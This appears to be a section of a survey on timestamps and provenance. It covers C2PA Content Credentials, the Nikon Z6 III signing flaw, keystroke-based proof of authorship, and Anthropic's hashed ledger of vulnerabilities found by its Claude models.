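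Commenters thought the proposed budget was far too low. One estimated that a full-time engineer would cost $130,000 to $250,000 a year. Another pointed out that the Archive held more than 100 petabytes, and that computing the hashes would require reading all of it. Todd had avoided that by using the Archive's own hashes, but he covered only about a thousandth as many items and had to accept SHA-1. The proposer conceded that his budget was probably wrong.

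Some commenters doubted that the timestamps would add much, because people would already be very surprised if the Archive had backdated anything. The proposer replied that hackers, a government or a corrupt employee could interfere with the Archive, and that the timestamps were meant as long-term protection. But he agreed that the benefit might be small for now, and became somewhat less sure that the work was urgent.

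A more practical difficulty is that files change. If an image-hosting site recompresses its pictures to save space, they look the same but have new hashes, so the old timestamps no longer match. The same happens when someone fixes a typo or changes the design of a blog. The proposer's answer was to keep the old version, prove its date, and argue that the differences do not matter. This requires an archive that still holds the old version, which brings back some of the trust in archives that the timestamps were supposed to replace.

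Another commenter said the main obstacle was social. Most people do not timestamp anything, so nobody will find it strange in ten years if someone cannot prove a video's date. A missing timestamp is stronger evidence of forgery when more genuine files have one. If 20% of genuine files have no timestamp and every later forgery lacks one, a missing timestamp divides the odds that a file is genuine by five. If only 1% of genuine files lack one, it divides the odds by 100. The proposer accepted that with 20% of content unstamped, people should not treat a missing timestamp alone as suspicious. Another commenter suggested starting with pictures of world leaders, where a successful forgery would do the most harm.

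Better proof can also harm people who don't want their documents authenticated. Google's mail servers sign the messages they send, so a thief who steals an old email can prove that it is genuine. The cryptographer Matthew Green has urged Google to publish its expired signing keys so that anyone could forge these signatures and they would no longer prove anything. This would not work for an email whose signature someone had timestamped before the keys were published.

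## Photographs, video and text offered as authentic

As the stolen emails illustrate, an outside date can keep a signature credible after its key can no longer be trusted. Camera and phone makers now combine signatures with outside dates to vouch for pictures. They follow Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. A camera that supports the standard attaches a signed record to each image file, stating which device made the picture and when. Editing programs can add to the record. Photo files have long contained such details, but they were unsigned, so anyone could change them.

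### One photograph from camera to reader

Suppose a reporter photographs a flooded street at 14:03 on May 3, 2026, with a camera that supports Content Credentials. The camera's software writes statements about the picture, called assertions, such as the camera model, the time on its clock and a hash of the image. It collects the hashes of these assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret key. A certificate, like the ones that CAs issue to websites, identifies the key's owner. C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls the assertions, the claim and the signature together a manifest.

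The picture's only date so far comes from the camera's clock, which the reporter can set. The software can therefore send a hash of the camera's signature to a timestamp authority, which signs that hash together with the time. The authority never receives the picture and does not vouch for its content.

A reader can open the picture in a program called a validator, which checks the credentials. The specification from C2PA describes the checks in this order:

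1. Check the camera's signature.
2. Check the timestamp.
3. Check whether the CA has revoked the camera's certificate.
4. Check the assertions.
5. Repeat the checks for any earlier files that went into this one.
6. Hash the image and compare the result with the signed hash.

The last check does not cover the whole file. The standard lets a camera leave some bytes out of the hash so that the photographer can, for example, delete the location later without invalidating the signature. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) used this gap to change the location in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, and a validator displayed the false location.

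A forger can also delete the whole manifest, and C2PA acknowledges that its design does not protect against this. As with timestamps, a missing credential will be strong evidence against a picture only when nearly all genuine pictures have one.

### The fields of a signed timestamp

The standard protocol for signed timestamps comes from Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, better known by its number, RFC 3161. The client sends the authority a hash, the name of the hash function and, optionally, a nonce. The authority replies with a signed token. For the flood photograph, the main fields might look like this:

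| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | SHA-256 hash of the camera's signature | Ties the token to one signature |
| Nonce | A 64-bit random number, copied from the request | Shows that the reply is new |
| Serial number | 48211907 | Distinguishes the token from all others by the same authority |
| Time | 2026-05-03, 14:03:20 UTC | States when the authority made the token |
| Accuracy | 1 second | Limits the error in the time |
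| Policy | A code for the authority's published rules | Tells users how the authority operates |
| Signature | Computed with a key reserved for timestamps | Lets anyone check that the other fields are genuine |

The client must reject the token if the hash or the nonce differs from what it sent. Without a nonce, an attacker on the network could answer a new request with a copy of an old reply for the same hash, and a client with no reliable clock would accept the old time. Even with a nonce, an attacker can delay a genuine reply, so Adams and colleagues advise clients to be suspicious of slow replies.

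The accuracy field turns the stated time into an interval. The authority made the token above between 14:03:19 and 14:03:21. If two tokens have times t₁ and t₂ and accuracies a₁ and a₂, a reader can be sure that the first came earlier only if

t₂ − t₁ > a₁ + a₂

If two timestamp tokens are each accurate to within one second and their times are 1.5 seconds apart, those times alone don't show which token came first. An authority that guarantees the order of its own tokens can indicate this in a separate field.

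The authority must not examine the hash beyond checking its length and type, and must not name the client in the token. This protects privacy, but a token therefore does not show how many other files the same client has stamped. The protocol requires authorities to use a trustworthy source of time but does not link tokens into a chain, so users still have to trust the authority to be honest.

### Dating a signature after its certificate has ended

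A certificate is valid for a limited period, and the CA can revoke it early if someone steals the key. Suppose a thief copies the reporter's camera key on September 10 and the CA revokes the certificate on September 12. The thief can then sign a fake flood picture and write May 3 in the assertions. The fake picture's signature will be as mathematically correct as the real one's, and both depend on the revoked certificate. Without a date from an outside source, a reader has to accept both pictures or reject both.

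A timestamp distinguishes the real photograph from the thief's. Adams and colleagues tell the verifier to take the date from the token, check that it falls within the certificate's validity period, and check that any revocation came after that date. The real photograph has a token from May 3 and passes. The thief cannot get a token dated earlier than September 10 from an honest authority. If he is quick, he can get one before the revocation on September 12, so a cautious verifier will wait until the owner has had time to report a theft.

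The same reasoning applies when a certificate expires. C2PA says trusted timestamps let validators keep checking signatures indefinitely, but this has not always worked in practice. Golaszewski and colleagues describe a picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

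A timestamp authority's key can expire or leak. If the authority retires the key in an orderly way and records the reason, its old tokens stay valid. If someone steals the key, readers can no longer tell genuine old tokens from backdated ones, as Buldas and colleagues warned. The authority's log of tokens or a second token from a different authority may help to distinguish them. Owners can also timestamp old tokens again before the key becomes too weak, as with Surety's seals.

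Golaszewski and colleagues found another weakness in how C2PA uses these tokens. The token refers to the camera's signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the token, so a forger can remove it and attach another. If the authorities are honest, the replacement can only have a later date. The new token still correctly proves that the signature existed by that date. But validators display the date without warning that the token may not be the original, so someone could pass off a picture of last month's flood as today's. The researchers propose putting signed, timestamped assertions in the record as evidence of when the camera made or signed the picture.

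### What a legal presumption adds

A photographer who relies on a timestamp in court may have to explain all this to a judge. The EU's 2014 eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic signatures and similar services, makes this easier for "qualified" timestamps. According to the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, the law presumes throughout the EU that their date and time are accurate and that nobody has altered the data bound to them. A court also may not reject any timestamp, qualified or not, merely because it is electronic.

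Only a provider on an official list can issue qualified timestamps. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) updated the technical standards for these timestamps. A provider must generate and keep its signing key in certified hardware, scan its network for weaknesses every quarter, and run or commission a simulated attack every year. It must also support RFC 3161 over an encrypted web connection. Supervisors presume that a provider that meets these standards complies with the law, but a provider can also show compliance in other ways.

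*eIDAS Qualified Timestamps*, a page by the vendor Anchorify, describes a qualified timestamp as shifting the burden of proof to whoever challenges it. With an ordinary timestamp, a challenger can demand evidence that the authority's clock was right and its key secure. With a qualified one, the challenger has to bring evidence that the date is wrong or that the data has changed, and pointing out that any company can be hacked would presumably not be enough.

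The regulation does not list what would count, but earlier cases suggest some possibilities. The challenger might show that a thief had the authority's key, that its clock had failed on the day of the timestamp, or that someone had found a collision in the hash function. The file might also contain something that did not exist at the stated time, such as the fonts from 2012 in Craig Wright's proposal dated 2007.

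The challenger can also accept the date but dispute the picture. If the authority stamped the camera's signature, the presumption covers when that signature existed and whether it has changed since, but not whether there was a flood.

### The Nikon camera that signed a picture it had not taken

On August 27, 2025, Nikon released software that added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack reported that he had made the Z6 III sign a picture taken by a different camera.

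Horshack used the multiple-exposure mode, which can lay a new exposure over a raw file (unprocessed sensor data) already on the memory card. According to Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025), the camera accepted a raw file from any Z6 III, not just its own. Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service* describes the test. Horshack photographed a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" with a second Z6 III without credentials. He moved the memory card to the first camera and used that picture as the base for a second exposure, taken with the lens cap on. Because the second exposure was blank, the result looked just like the graphic, but it had the first camera's signature and a public validator accepted it.

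Horshack then bypassed the second camera's lens. He wrote software to encode any image in Nikon's raw format, and put an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner into an existing raw file. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the camera signed an exact digital copy of the AI picture.

Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4 and suspended the service. Later that month it told users it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. The suspension stopped cameras from getting new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service, which then removed the certificate.

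Validators did not check for the revocation by default. PetaPixel reports that Horshack's pictures failed validation when he forced the check. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's validator still classified an AI image signed by Horshack's camera as valid, while another validator classified it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. They date the revocation to November, which is hard to reconcile with PetaPixel's September report that a forced check rejected the pictures.

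C2PA makes checking whether a certificate has been revoked optional to protect privacy, because a validator that looks up a certificate's status reveals which certificate its user is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer validators to download a list of all revoked certificates, which would reveal less, but the specification forbids this.

External timestamps could not have separated the genuine photographs from the false ones. When a signing key is stolen, signatures made before the theft remain valid. But Nikon's flaw had existed since the launch, so genuine and false pictures came from the same few weeks. Nikon told its users that none of the credentials could serve as proof any longer.

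A timestamp on the pug picture would have been accurate, and the camera's signature was genuine. Only the claim that the camera had captured the scene was false. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) states that a valid signature shows that statements have not changed since someone signed them with a certain key, not that they are true. Fixing Nikon's software would not entirely remove the problem, since any camera can photograph an AI picture on a good screen.

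### Dating pictures without a connection

The reporter at the flood may have no signal. If the camera can't get a timestamp until evening, the timestamp shows only that the signature existed by then. Google (2025) describes how the Pixel 10 avoids this problem with a built-in timestamp authority. A secure part of the phone keeps a clock separate from the one the user can set. The phone corrects this clock regularly while online and keeps it running offline as long as the phone stays on. When the user takes a picture, the phone signs the time immediately.

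The timestamp now comes from inside the generator's own phone. It is external only because the owner is not supposed to be able to control it, so readers have to trust Google's chips and software. Someone who extracted the timestamping key could presumably sign any date, and no other customer would hold a certificate contradicting it. With Surety's system, other customers would.

Secure hardware still makes a large difference. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude that credentials from a conventional offline camera cannot give high confidence, and that devices need a protected area of hardware to provide it. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, from January 2026, lets a certificate indicate how secure the signing device is. Google says the Pixel's camera app has reached Assurance Level 2, the highest C2PA has defined.

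### C2PA in 2026

C2PA (2026) says that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials, and that version 2.3 of its standard extends them to live video and plain text documents. In late 2025 it launched a programme to certify products, which it says helps ensure that those displaying its badge handle credentials accurately.

Golaszewski and colleagues disagree. They say certification depends largely on what companies report about their own products, and nobody inspects the source code. They conclude that the standard does not meet its security goals, and advise against relying on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Version 2.3 includes some of their suggestions, but they write that version 2.4, published in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

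Their examples of validators giving contradictory answers are hard to dismiss, since the answers cannot both be right. But several of the faults are in the validators, so developers could fix them without replacing any cameras. For example, a validator could always check for revocation and could describe a timestamp as the latest possible date of signing. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, yet Young and colleagues also warn against overreliance. They recommend that public validators consider showing only high-confidence results and clearly mark any others they show.

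### Video and the time needed to forge it

Content Credentials require readers to trust a manufacturer. The forum post *Proof of posteriority* explores a way to authenticate video without that trust. It applies both methods from its rental-car example to a single film, showing a block hash in view and then depositing a hash of the film. These set the earliest and latest dates at which the film could have been made. If nobody could have faked it between those dates, it must be real.

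The difficulty is that a forger can do most of the work beforehand. He prepares a fake video showing a blank sheet of paper, waits for the block hash and inserts it digitally. Let L be the length of the film, I the time he needs for the insertion, and W the time between the publication of the block hash and the deposit of the film. An honest person needs at least L to shoot the film, so W cannot be shorter than L. The forger succeeds if I is no longer than W. The method therefore works only if

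I > W ≥ L

which means that inserting the hash must take longer than playing the film.

In practice the window W is longer than the film's length L. If Bitcoin is used to set both ends of the window, a one-minute film might easily have a window of 20 minutes, and a forger whose computer needs 15 minutes to doctor one minute of film would still succeed. A randomness beacon that publishes every few seconds, together with an RFC 3161 timestamp, could reduce the window to little more than a minute. The forger would then have to work at about the speed of playback.

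Forgers can probably already add a newly published hash to footage they prepared earlier. Broadcasters of American football have drawn a virtual line across the field in real time since 1998, and it appears to lie beneath the players' feet. They have to measure their cameras' positions first, but a forger who prepares his own footage can do that too. Generating a whole scene is harder than adding writing to it, yet the software company Lightricks reported in 2024 that its LTX-Video model could make five seconds of low-resolution video in two seconds on one high-end chip. A long, detailed film may take much longer, but the forger can generate it before the hash appears and add the hash afterwards.

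The post's author suggested making the hash affect the whole picture. The person filming could write the hash on a transparent sheet and keep spinning the sheet in front of the lens, or move the camera up and down in a pattern that encodes the hash. They could also film through a tank of glittering water in which rising bubbles represent the digits, or shake a string of clear and mirrored beads in front of the scene. A forger would then have to work out how light from every part of the scene passes through the beads, which the author hoped would take longer than filming real beads.

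The author was not sure any of these would work. A camera's resolution may be too low to record the fine reflections that are hard to compute, and someone may find a mathematical shortcut. A generator also does not have to compute the reflections correctly if viewers cannot spot the errors. He expected any method to stop working as computers improved. A film made before then would keep its value only if people agreed that nobody could have forged it at the time.

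One reader expected AI video generation to become faster than real time, which would defeat the scheme, but noted that proving a video existed by a certain time would still have some value. Before an unexpected event, a forger does not know what to fake. If a bridge collapses at noon and a passer-by timestamps a film of it at 12:02, a forger would have had two minutes to learn what had happened and produce footage consistent with everyone else's. Faster generation makes this easier, but the forger still has to find out details such as which side of the bridge fell. This does not help with a staged speech or a dented rental car, which a forger can plan weeks in advance.

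### Recording how someone typed a text

No lens or sensor captures a text, and a timestamp on a finished essay does not show whether someone wrote it or copied it from a chatbot. In *Witnessd*, Condrey (2026) proposes recording the typing instead and calls the result a "proof of process".

His software adds a delay of between 0.5 and 3 milliseconds to each keystroke, too short for the typist to notice. It computes each delay from a secret number, the keystroke's position in the sequence, a hash of the document at that moment, the typing rhythm and the previous delay. It records the delays in a hash chain but does not store the text or which keys the author pressed. A verifier who has the secret can recompute every delay and check whether the record fits the document.

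Three other checks support this one:

- Hashes of the record go to Bitcoin, through OpenTimestamps, and to an RFC 3161 authority. These outside anchors limit how late the author could have made it.
- Between stages of the document, the software runs a verifiable delay function, a calculation that many computers working together cannot speed up. It proves that some minimum time passed. At the paper's settings one calculation takes about 50 milliseconds, so covering a 47-minute session would take more than 56,000 of them in a row.
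- The software compares the keystrokes that reach the application with those that arrive from the keyboard itself. This catches a program that merely pretends to type.

In Condrey's tests, all 1,000 genuine records passed and all 30,000 attempted forgeries failed. He puts the probability of guessing 50 delays, each with 2,500 possible values, at

(1/2500)^50 ≈ 10^−170

This figure assumes that the forger does not have the secret. But the author is the person most likely to forge the record, and the secret is on the author's computer. Condrey acknowledges that someone with full control of the operating system can copy the secret and forge the evidence. Special security chips make this harder. His strictest level of protection against false input also requires a keyboard that can prove its identity, presumably because someone could otherwise plug in a cheap device that acts as a keyboard and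 types a prepared text.

*Proof of Process*, a draft specification that Condrey submitted to the IETF in February 2026, records the typist's natural timing instead of adding delays, and treats the computer's clock as untrusted. Condrey does not claim that it detects AI writing or makes forgery impossible, only that it makes forgery require substantial resources.

Condrey argues that such records should force a challenger to be more specific than "it could have been faked." The challenger would have to allege, for example, that someone took control of the operating system between 14:00 and 14:47, and investigators could then look for signs of it. A qualified timestamp has a similar effect in court, and this approach may work well against a claim that the author assembled the record afterwards.

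It does not work against the simplest explanation, that the author read a chatbot's essay off a phone and typed it out. A challenger who suspects this does not have to allege a break-in, because every part of the record would be genuine. Condrey admits this: "A human who types AI output produces valid evidence." He considers it a basic limit of any proof that records only the process.

The draft specification also counts how many characters the author adds and deletes between stages, so an essay typed straight through might look suspicious. But a careful cheat could add false starts and corrections. Copying a 2,000-word essay takes 50 minutes at 40 words a minute, and the cheat can pay someone else to do it.

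## Anthropic's sealed list of software vulnerabilities

A software vulnerability is a mistake that lets an attacker crash a program, read its data or take over the computer. A company that finds one in other people's software can't safely publish the details until the maintainers release a correction, called a patch, because attackers could use them against everyone who runs the program. But while the company keeps quiet, nobody can check that it found anything.

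The AI company Anthropic faced this choice on April 7, 2026, when it announced the language model Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found thousands of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, and that over 99% of all the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. They described a few patched bugs in detail, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. They admitted that withholding details of the rest made some claims hard to verify, and published the hashes of fifteen documents that they promised to release later.

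### The fifteen hashes of April 7

Seven of the documents are vulnerability reports, and the other eight are proofs of concept, which are programs that exploit a vulnerability. The documents concern web browsers, operating systems, cryptography libraries, a smartphone's lock screen and a virtual machine monitor, the software that isolates a cloud provider's customers from one another. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to its document within 135 days of reporting the vulnerability to the affected party.

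If Anthropic reported a bug on April 7, that deadline fell on August 20. But outsiders do not know when it reported most of these bugs, and a bug it does not report has no deadline. They can work out a latest due date for one document, which concerns a cryptography library flaw that became public on the morning of April 7. Anthropic had presumably reported the flaw by then, so the document was due by August 20 at the latest.

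A copy of the post saved on July 17 still showed all fifteen hashes and no links. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic has opened any of them since. It has published details of some bugs that may be on the list. For example, it has since named a flaw in Firecracker, which fits the April description of a "memory-safe" virtual machine monitor because it is written in Rust, a memory-safe language. But a later write-up of the same bug will have a different hash, so only the document that Anthropic hashed in April can open the commitment.

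According to a footnote in the post, the hashes prove nothing about what is in the files, and "they could be empty". Readers can't rule out that the files are full of nonsense, but they can rule out that the files are empty, because the hash of an empty file is a fixed, well-known value and none of the fifteen hashes matches it.

The post's appendix correctly concludes that Anthropic cannot swap in a different file later, but it gives the wrong reason. It says that the scheme relies on pre-image resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly start from a hash and find a file that produces it, and that a swap is impossible "for similar reasons". Preventing a swap depends on two other properties. Second pre-image resistance stops someone who has one file from finding another with the same hash. Collision resistance matters more here, because Anthropic chose the files itself and could otherwise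 have prepared two versions with the same hash in advance. MD5 still has pre-image resistance in practice, but that did not stop Stevens and his colleagues from preparing their twelve forecasts.

The April hashes use SHA3-224, whose output is 224 bits long. Finding a collision by brute force would take about 2^112 attempts, and finding a first or second pre-image would take about 2^224. Both are infeasible, so Anthropic cannot swap in different files that match the hashes.

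Fifteen documents also cover little of a claim about thousands of vulnerabilities. Anthropic could have put every report it held that day into a Merkle tree and published the root with the number of reports. With 4,000 reports, proving that any one of them was in the tree would have taken only twelve hashes. Some reports might still have been worthless, but each one Anthropic later revealed would have counted towards the April claim.

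### The disclosure ledger

On May 22 Anthropic opened a public dashboard with a much longer list of hashes, which it calls the disclosure ledger. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, described it the next day on a security mailing list. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, pointed out that "disclosed" on the dashboard means reported to the maintainers, not made public. The numbers have grown since:

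| | May 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Ledger entries | 1,611 | 7,349 |

The November figures come from Anthropic (2026) and cover other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview. Of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside firm's check, and Anthropic warns that these may include false alarms.

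Each ledger entry is a SHA-3-512 hash of a short text file in JSON, a standard format that pairs each field's name with its value. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the fields, which include an identifier, the project, the bug's title, type and location, and when Anthropic discovered and logged it. Other fields contain two severity ratings (one from Claude and one from the outside firm), a description, technical details, the steps to reproduce the bug and the hash of the program that exploits it. If Anthropic does not know a value when it computes the hash, or chooses not to commit to it, the field contains "null".

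Before Anthropic notifies the maintainer, the ledger shows only the hash and a commitment date. After sending the report, Anthropic adds the status, the severity ratings and the discovery date. It names the project and the type of bug only when the disclosure window closes. It then publishes a page about the finding, called a card, usually with the JSON file.

The file contains no secret random value to stop someone from guessing its contents. Its identifier makes guessing harder because it ends in eight characters that look random. They seem to come from an alphabet of 32, which would allow 32^8, or about 10^12, combinations. Someone who suspected a particular bug would also have to guess the exact title and the time of logging to the second. This is probably enough to protect a full report, but an entry whose fields are mostly null is easier to guess. A random 128-bit field would make guessing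 infeasible and take almost no effort to add.

### Opening one entry

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-87DJGDRB · wolfssl/wolfssl* describes a vulnerability in wolfSSL, a library that programs use to encrypt their connections. A malformed certificate could make wolfSSL copy 64 bytes from a block of memory that held only 8, which might crash the program or leak neighbouring data. A reader can check the entry in five steps.

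1. Find the entry's hash, which begins f35e4f41 and has 128 hexadecimal digits, preferably in an old copy of the ledger.
2. Download the file preimage.json from the card. The card displays the same text with extra spaces and line breaks, which would change the hash.
3. Compute the file's SHA-3-512 hash, for example with the command `openssl dgst -sha3-512 preimage.json`.
4. Compare the result with the hash from the first step.
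5. Compare the card with the JSON file field by field, since the hash covers only the file.

The last step matters because the card contains more than Anthropic sealed. According to the card, Anthropic sealed its analysis "at approval", but the JSON file doesn't include the card's long crash trace. The file does include the description, the location and the steps to reproduce the bug. Its fields for the outside firm's rating, the exploit program's hash and the version of the code that Claude examined are all null.

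Another wolfSSL entry commits Anthropic to far less. The card in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl* explains over several paragraphs how an attacker could forge signatures, but in the JSON file the description, location, technical details and reproduction steps are null. A matching hash would confirm only the title, "eccsi universal signature forgery via r 0 s 0 missing s", and a few labels. The title identifies the bug, but the hash wouldn't show when Anthropic wrote the explanation. Anthropic must have written part of it after the stated commitment date of April 5, because it names the wolfSSL version that contains the fix, which came out on April 8 according to the security company Penligent.

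### The stated date and the witnessed date

If a reader takes both the hash and the file from today's card, a match shows only that the file produces that hash. Anthropic supplied both, so the match doesn't show when the file was written. To show that Anthropic knew of the memory bug before the public did, the reader needs a copy of the hash that someone else saved before wolfSSL released its patch, which the card dates to June 24.

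The card gives May 17 as the day Anthropic committed to the finding, but nobody outside the company could have seen the hash until the ledger opened on May 22. The five-day gap makes no difference here, but such gaps can be much longer. In June, Garrity (2026), an analyst at the security company VulnCheck, found that the ledger had not changed since its launch (*Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). He later wrote that Anthropic did not update it until late August, and Anthropic's own notes mention an update on August 26. If Anthropic sealed a finding on May 23, outsiders had to wait more than three months to see the hash.

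Suppose a rival had published a bug on July 15, and the August update had then added an entry for the same bug with a commitment date of June 10. The ledger would look the same whether Anthropic had sealed the entry in June or written it after reading the rival's report.

The dashboard's wording on this point has changed. In a copy of the May version on a Hacker News mirror, Anthropic wrote that a finding's "existence and commitment date can be proved without revealing its content". In another saved extract, from its *Disclosure ledger*, Anthropic wrote that the hash of a validated finding "is published immediately as proof of possession". That cannot have been true between May and August. By November, Anthropic wrote instead that "Date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. This caveat is accurate, and it means "Date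 committed" is not evidence of when Anthropic made the commitment.

Other dates on the cards also seem to record when someone updated a database. The signature-forgery card dates the patch to May 7, a month after the fixed version came out. A third wolfSSL card, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026), dates the report, the maintainer's acknowledgment and the patch all to May 7. The forgery card dates its own public reveal to May 20, two days before the ledger was public. These dates look more like batch data entry than attempts to claim priority, but an outsider can't correct them from the ledger alone.

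Anthropic may not have been the first to find some of these bugs. In a second article, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. He had already mentioned an OpenSSL bug that another company, AISLE, supplied a fix for well before Anthropic's report.

### The ledger under the four conditions

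A dated commitment has to be early, binding, held by someone else and one of a known number.

The ledger provides good evidence of timing for bugs that were still secret when their hashes first appeared, but no such evidence for findings that were already public when it launched. Garrity counted 27 fixed findings at that point, and for those the public received the hash and the details at the same time.

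The hash function binds Anthropic to each JSON file, though not to fields it left null. Anthropic can edit a finding, but it then adds a new entry with a new hash and marks the old entry as withdrawn.

The list's weakest point is that Anthropic keeps it on its own website, under its own policies. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash. It also promises to keep displaying a finding's details after it opens an entry, unless it later cancels the opening, in which case it withholds the report and the JSON file. Each snapshot of the dashboard carries a checksum, a single hash of all the underlying data, which anyone can use to test whether a saved copy is intact. But if Anthropic deleted an entry, it could compute a new checksum for the shorter list. The November snapshot is revision 40, so checking that a hash has survived every revision would require copies of the earlier ones.

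The ledger accounts for the number of commitments better than most of the records in earlier sections. Readers can see the total of 7,349 and count the withdrawn entries, so Anthropic cannot quietly drop a bad finding after listing it. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing its contents, the public never learns what the finding claimed. It might withdraw a finding because it was a false alarm, because others already knew about the bug, or to correct a typing error. The ledger also omits most of the 37,966 candidates because it covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report.

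The total may count some vulnerabilities more than once. Anthropic announced that three of its November counts were lower than in October because many reported findings had turned out to duplicate its other findings. It marked these entries instead of deleting them, so anyone who trusts the current list can see the correction. Someone who doesn't trust it could check the correction against a saved October copy.

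### Dates that other people hold

For bugs that are already public, records outside Anthropic can prove more than the ledger. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* describes a critical flaw that let an attacker forge certificates for any website. Outsiders can't check its hash because Anthropic is withholding the JSON file, which it says mentions other findings that are still secret. But the flaw also has an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026), a copy of that entry, shows that wolfSSL reserved the number on March 30 and published the details on April 9. The reservation is weak evidence, since an organisation can reserve numbers before it knows what they are for. Penligent adds that wolfSSL merged the fix on April 6 and credited Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic with reporting the flaw. If the credit is right, Anthropic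 knew about the bug by April 6, more than six weeks before its ledger was public.

Maintainers hold even better evidence for bugs that are still secret, because each has Anthropic's report in their own mailbox, dated by their own mail server. A maintainer could confirm when the report arrived without revealing what it said. If Anthropic put the ledger hash in every report, the maintainers of 680 projects would each have a dated copy of the relevant commitment. They would have no such copy for findings that Anthropic has sealed but not yet reported.

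Ordinary saved copies of the dashboard also help. Coopersmith's email, which hundreds of subscribers presumably received, records the counts at launch but not the hashes. A web archive's copy of the full list would show that each hash on it existed by the date of the copy.

Anthropic could provide such dates routinely. Neither the dashboard nor its explanatory page mentions a newspaper, a timestamp authority, a public ledger or any other outside anchor, and readers cannot check dates against an anchor Anthropic hasn't disclosed. Sending each snapshot's checksum to OpenTimestamps would cost nothing, and a reader with the snapshot's data could then prove that every hash in it existed by a certain day. Anchoring each hash on the day Anthropic computes it would also avoid the long waits between updates.

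Anthropic has promised never to remove a hash. For readers to be able to check this, it would need a transparency log with consistency proofs, and witnesses who co-sign the log so that Anthropic can't show different lists to different readers. Adding an anchor now could not strengthen the evidence for the May dates or fill in a field that Anthropic had sealed as null.

### What the critics said, and the evidence since

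In April, the complaint that nobody could check Anthropic's claims was largely fair. flyingpenguin's blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* objected that Anthropic's 244-page document on Mythos gave seven pages to the claim that the model was too dangerous to release, and that those pages contained no CVE numbers, standard severity scores or baseline for comparison. Garrity found only one CVE number for a Mythos discovery in the launch material, for a flaw in FreeBSD, and noticed in June that it was missing from the ledger, which now includes it.

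Maintainers have since patched 629 of the findings, and those in the ledger have received 230 CVE numbers and 503 GitHub security advisories. A few of the fixes may have come from other people's reports, but maintainers do not usually change their code for a bug that does not exist. Outsiders can therefore check whether Claude finds real vulnerabilities without relying on Anthropic's records.

The claim about severity has held up less well. Outside firms engaged by Anthropic rated 1,411 of the 1,868 findings in its comparison as high or critical, and agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 88% of cases. But for findings that maintainers had also rated, Garrity found that Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. For example, Claude and the outside firm both rated the memory bug in wolfSSL high, while wolfSSL rated it low. Anthropic replies that maintainers often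 apply rules specific to their own projects. That may explain some of the difference, but maintainers also tend to know which parts of the code an attacker can reach.

Garrity also doubts the confirmation rate, which was 91.4% when he wrote. He counted 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries and only 202 fixed ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details or learns that others knew of the bug. Garrity cites more direct evidence from Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project and received five findings. One was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Five findings from one project are too few to establish the rate for thousands, but Stenberg knows the code and does not work for Anthropic.

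The number of vulnerabilities Anthropic held on April 7 is unproven. Anthropic said publicly that it had reported 1,596 to maintainers by May 22, so it is plausible that it had thousands of candidates six weeks earlier. The maintainers' emails could confirm the number of reports, but not how many of the reported vulnerabilities Anthropic already had in April.

The ledger covers only open-source software. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that language models do best on widely used open-source programs, which resemble their training data, and are probably worst at finding bugs in medical devices, industrial controls and old embedded systems. The April post also claimed successes against closed-source phones and desktop operating systems, but the public evidence for those is still mainly two unopened hashes.

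## Tests of AI systems whose answers are sealed or do not yet exist

Whereas Anthropic sealed its findings to keep them from attackers, people who test AI systems seal answers to keep the systems from copying them. A language model learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet, so when it answers a published question correctly, it may have worked out the answer or copied it from that text. An examiner can rule out copying by asking questions whose answers nobody has published, or questions about future events.

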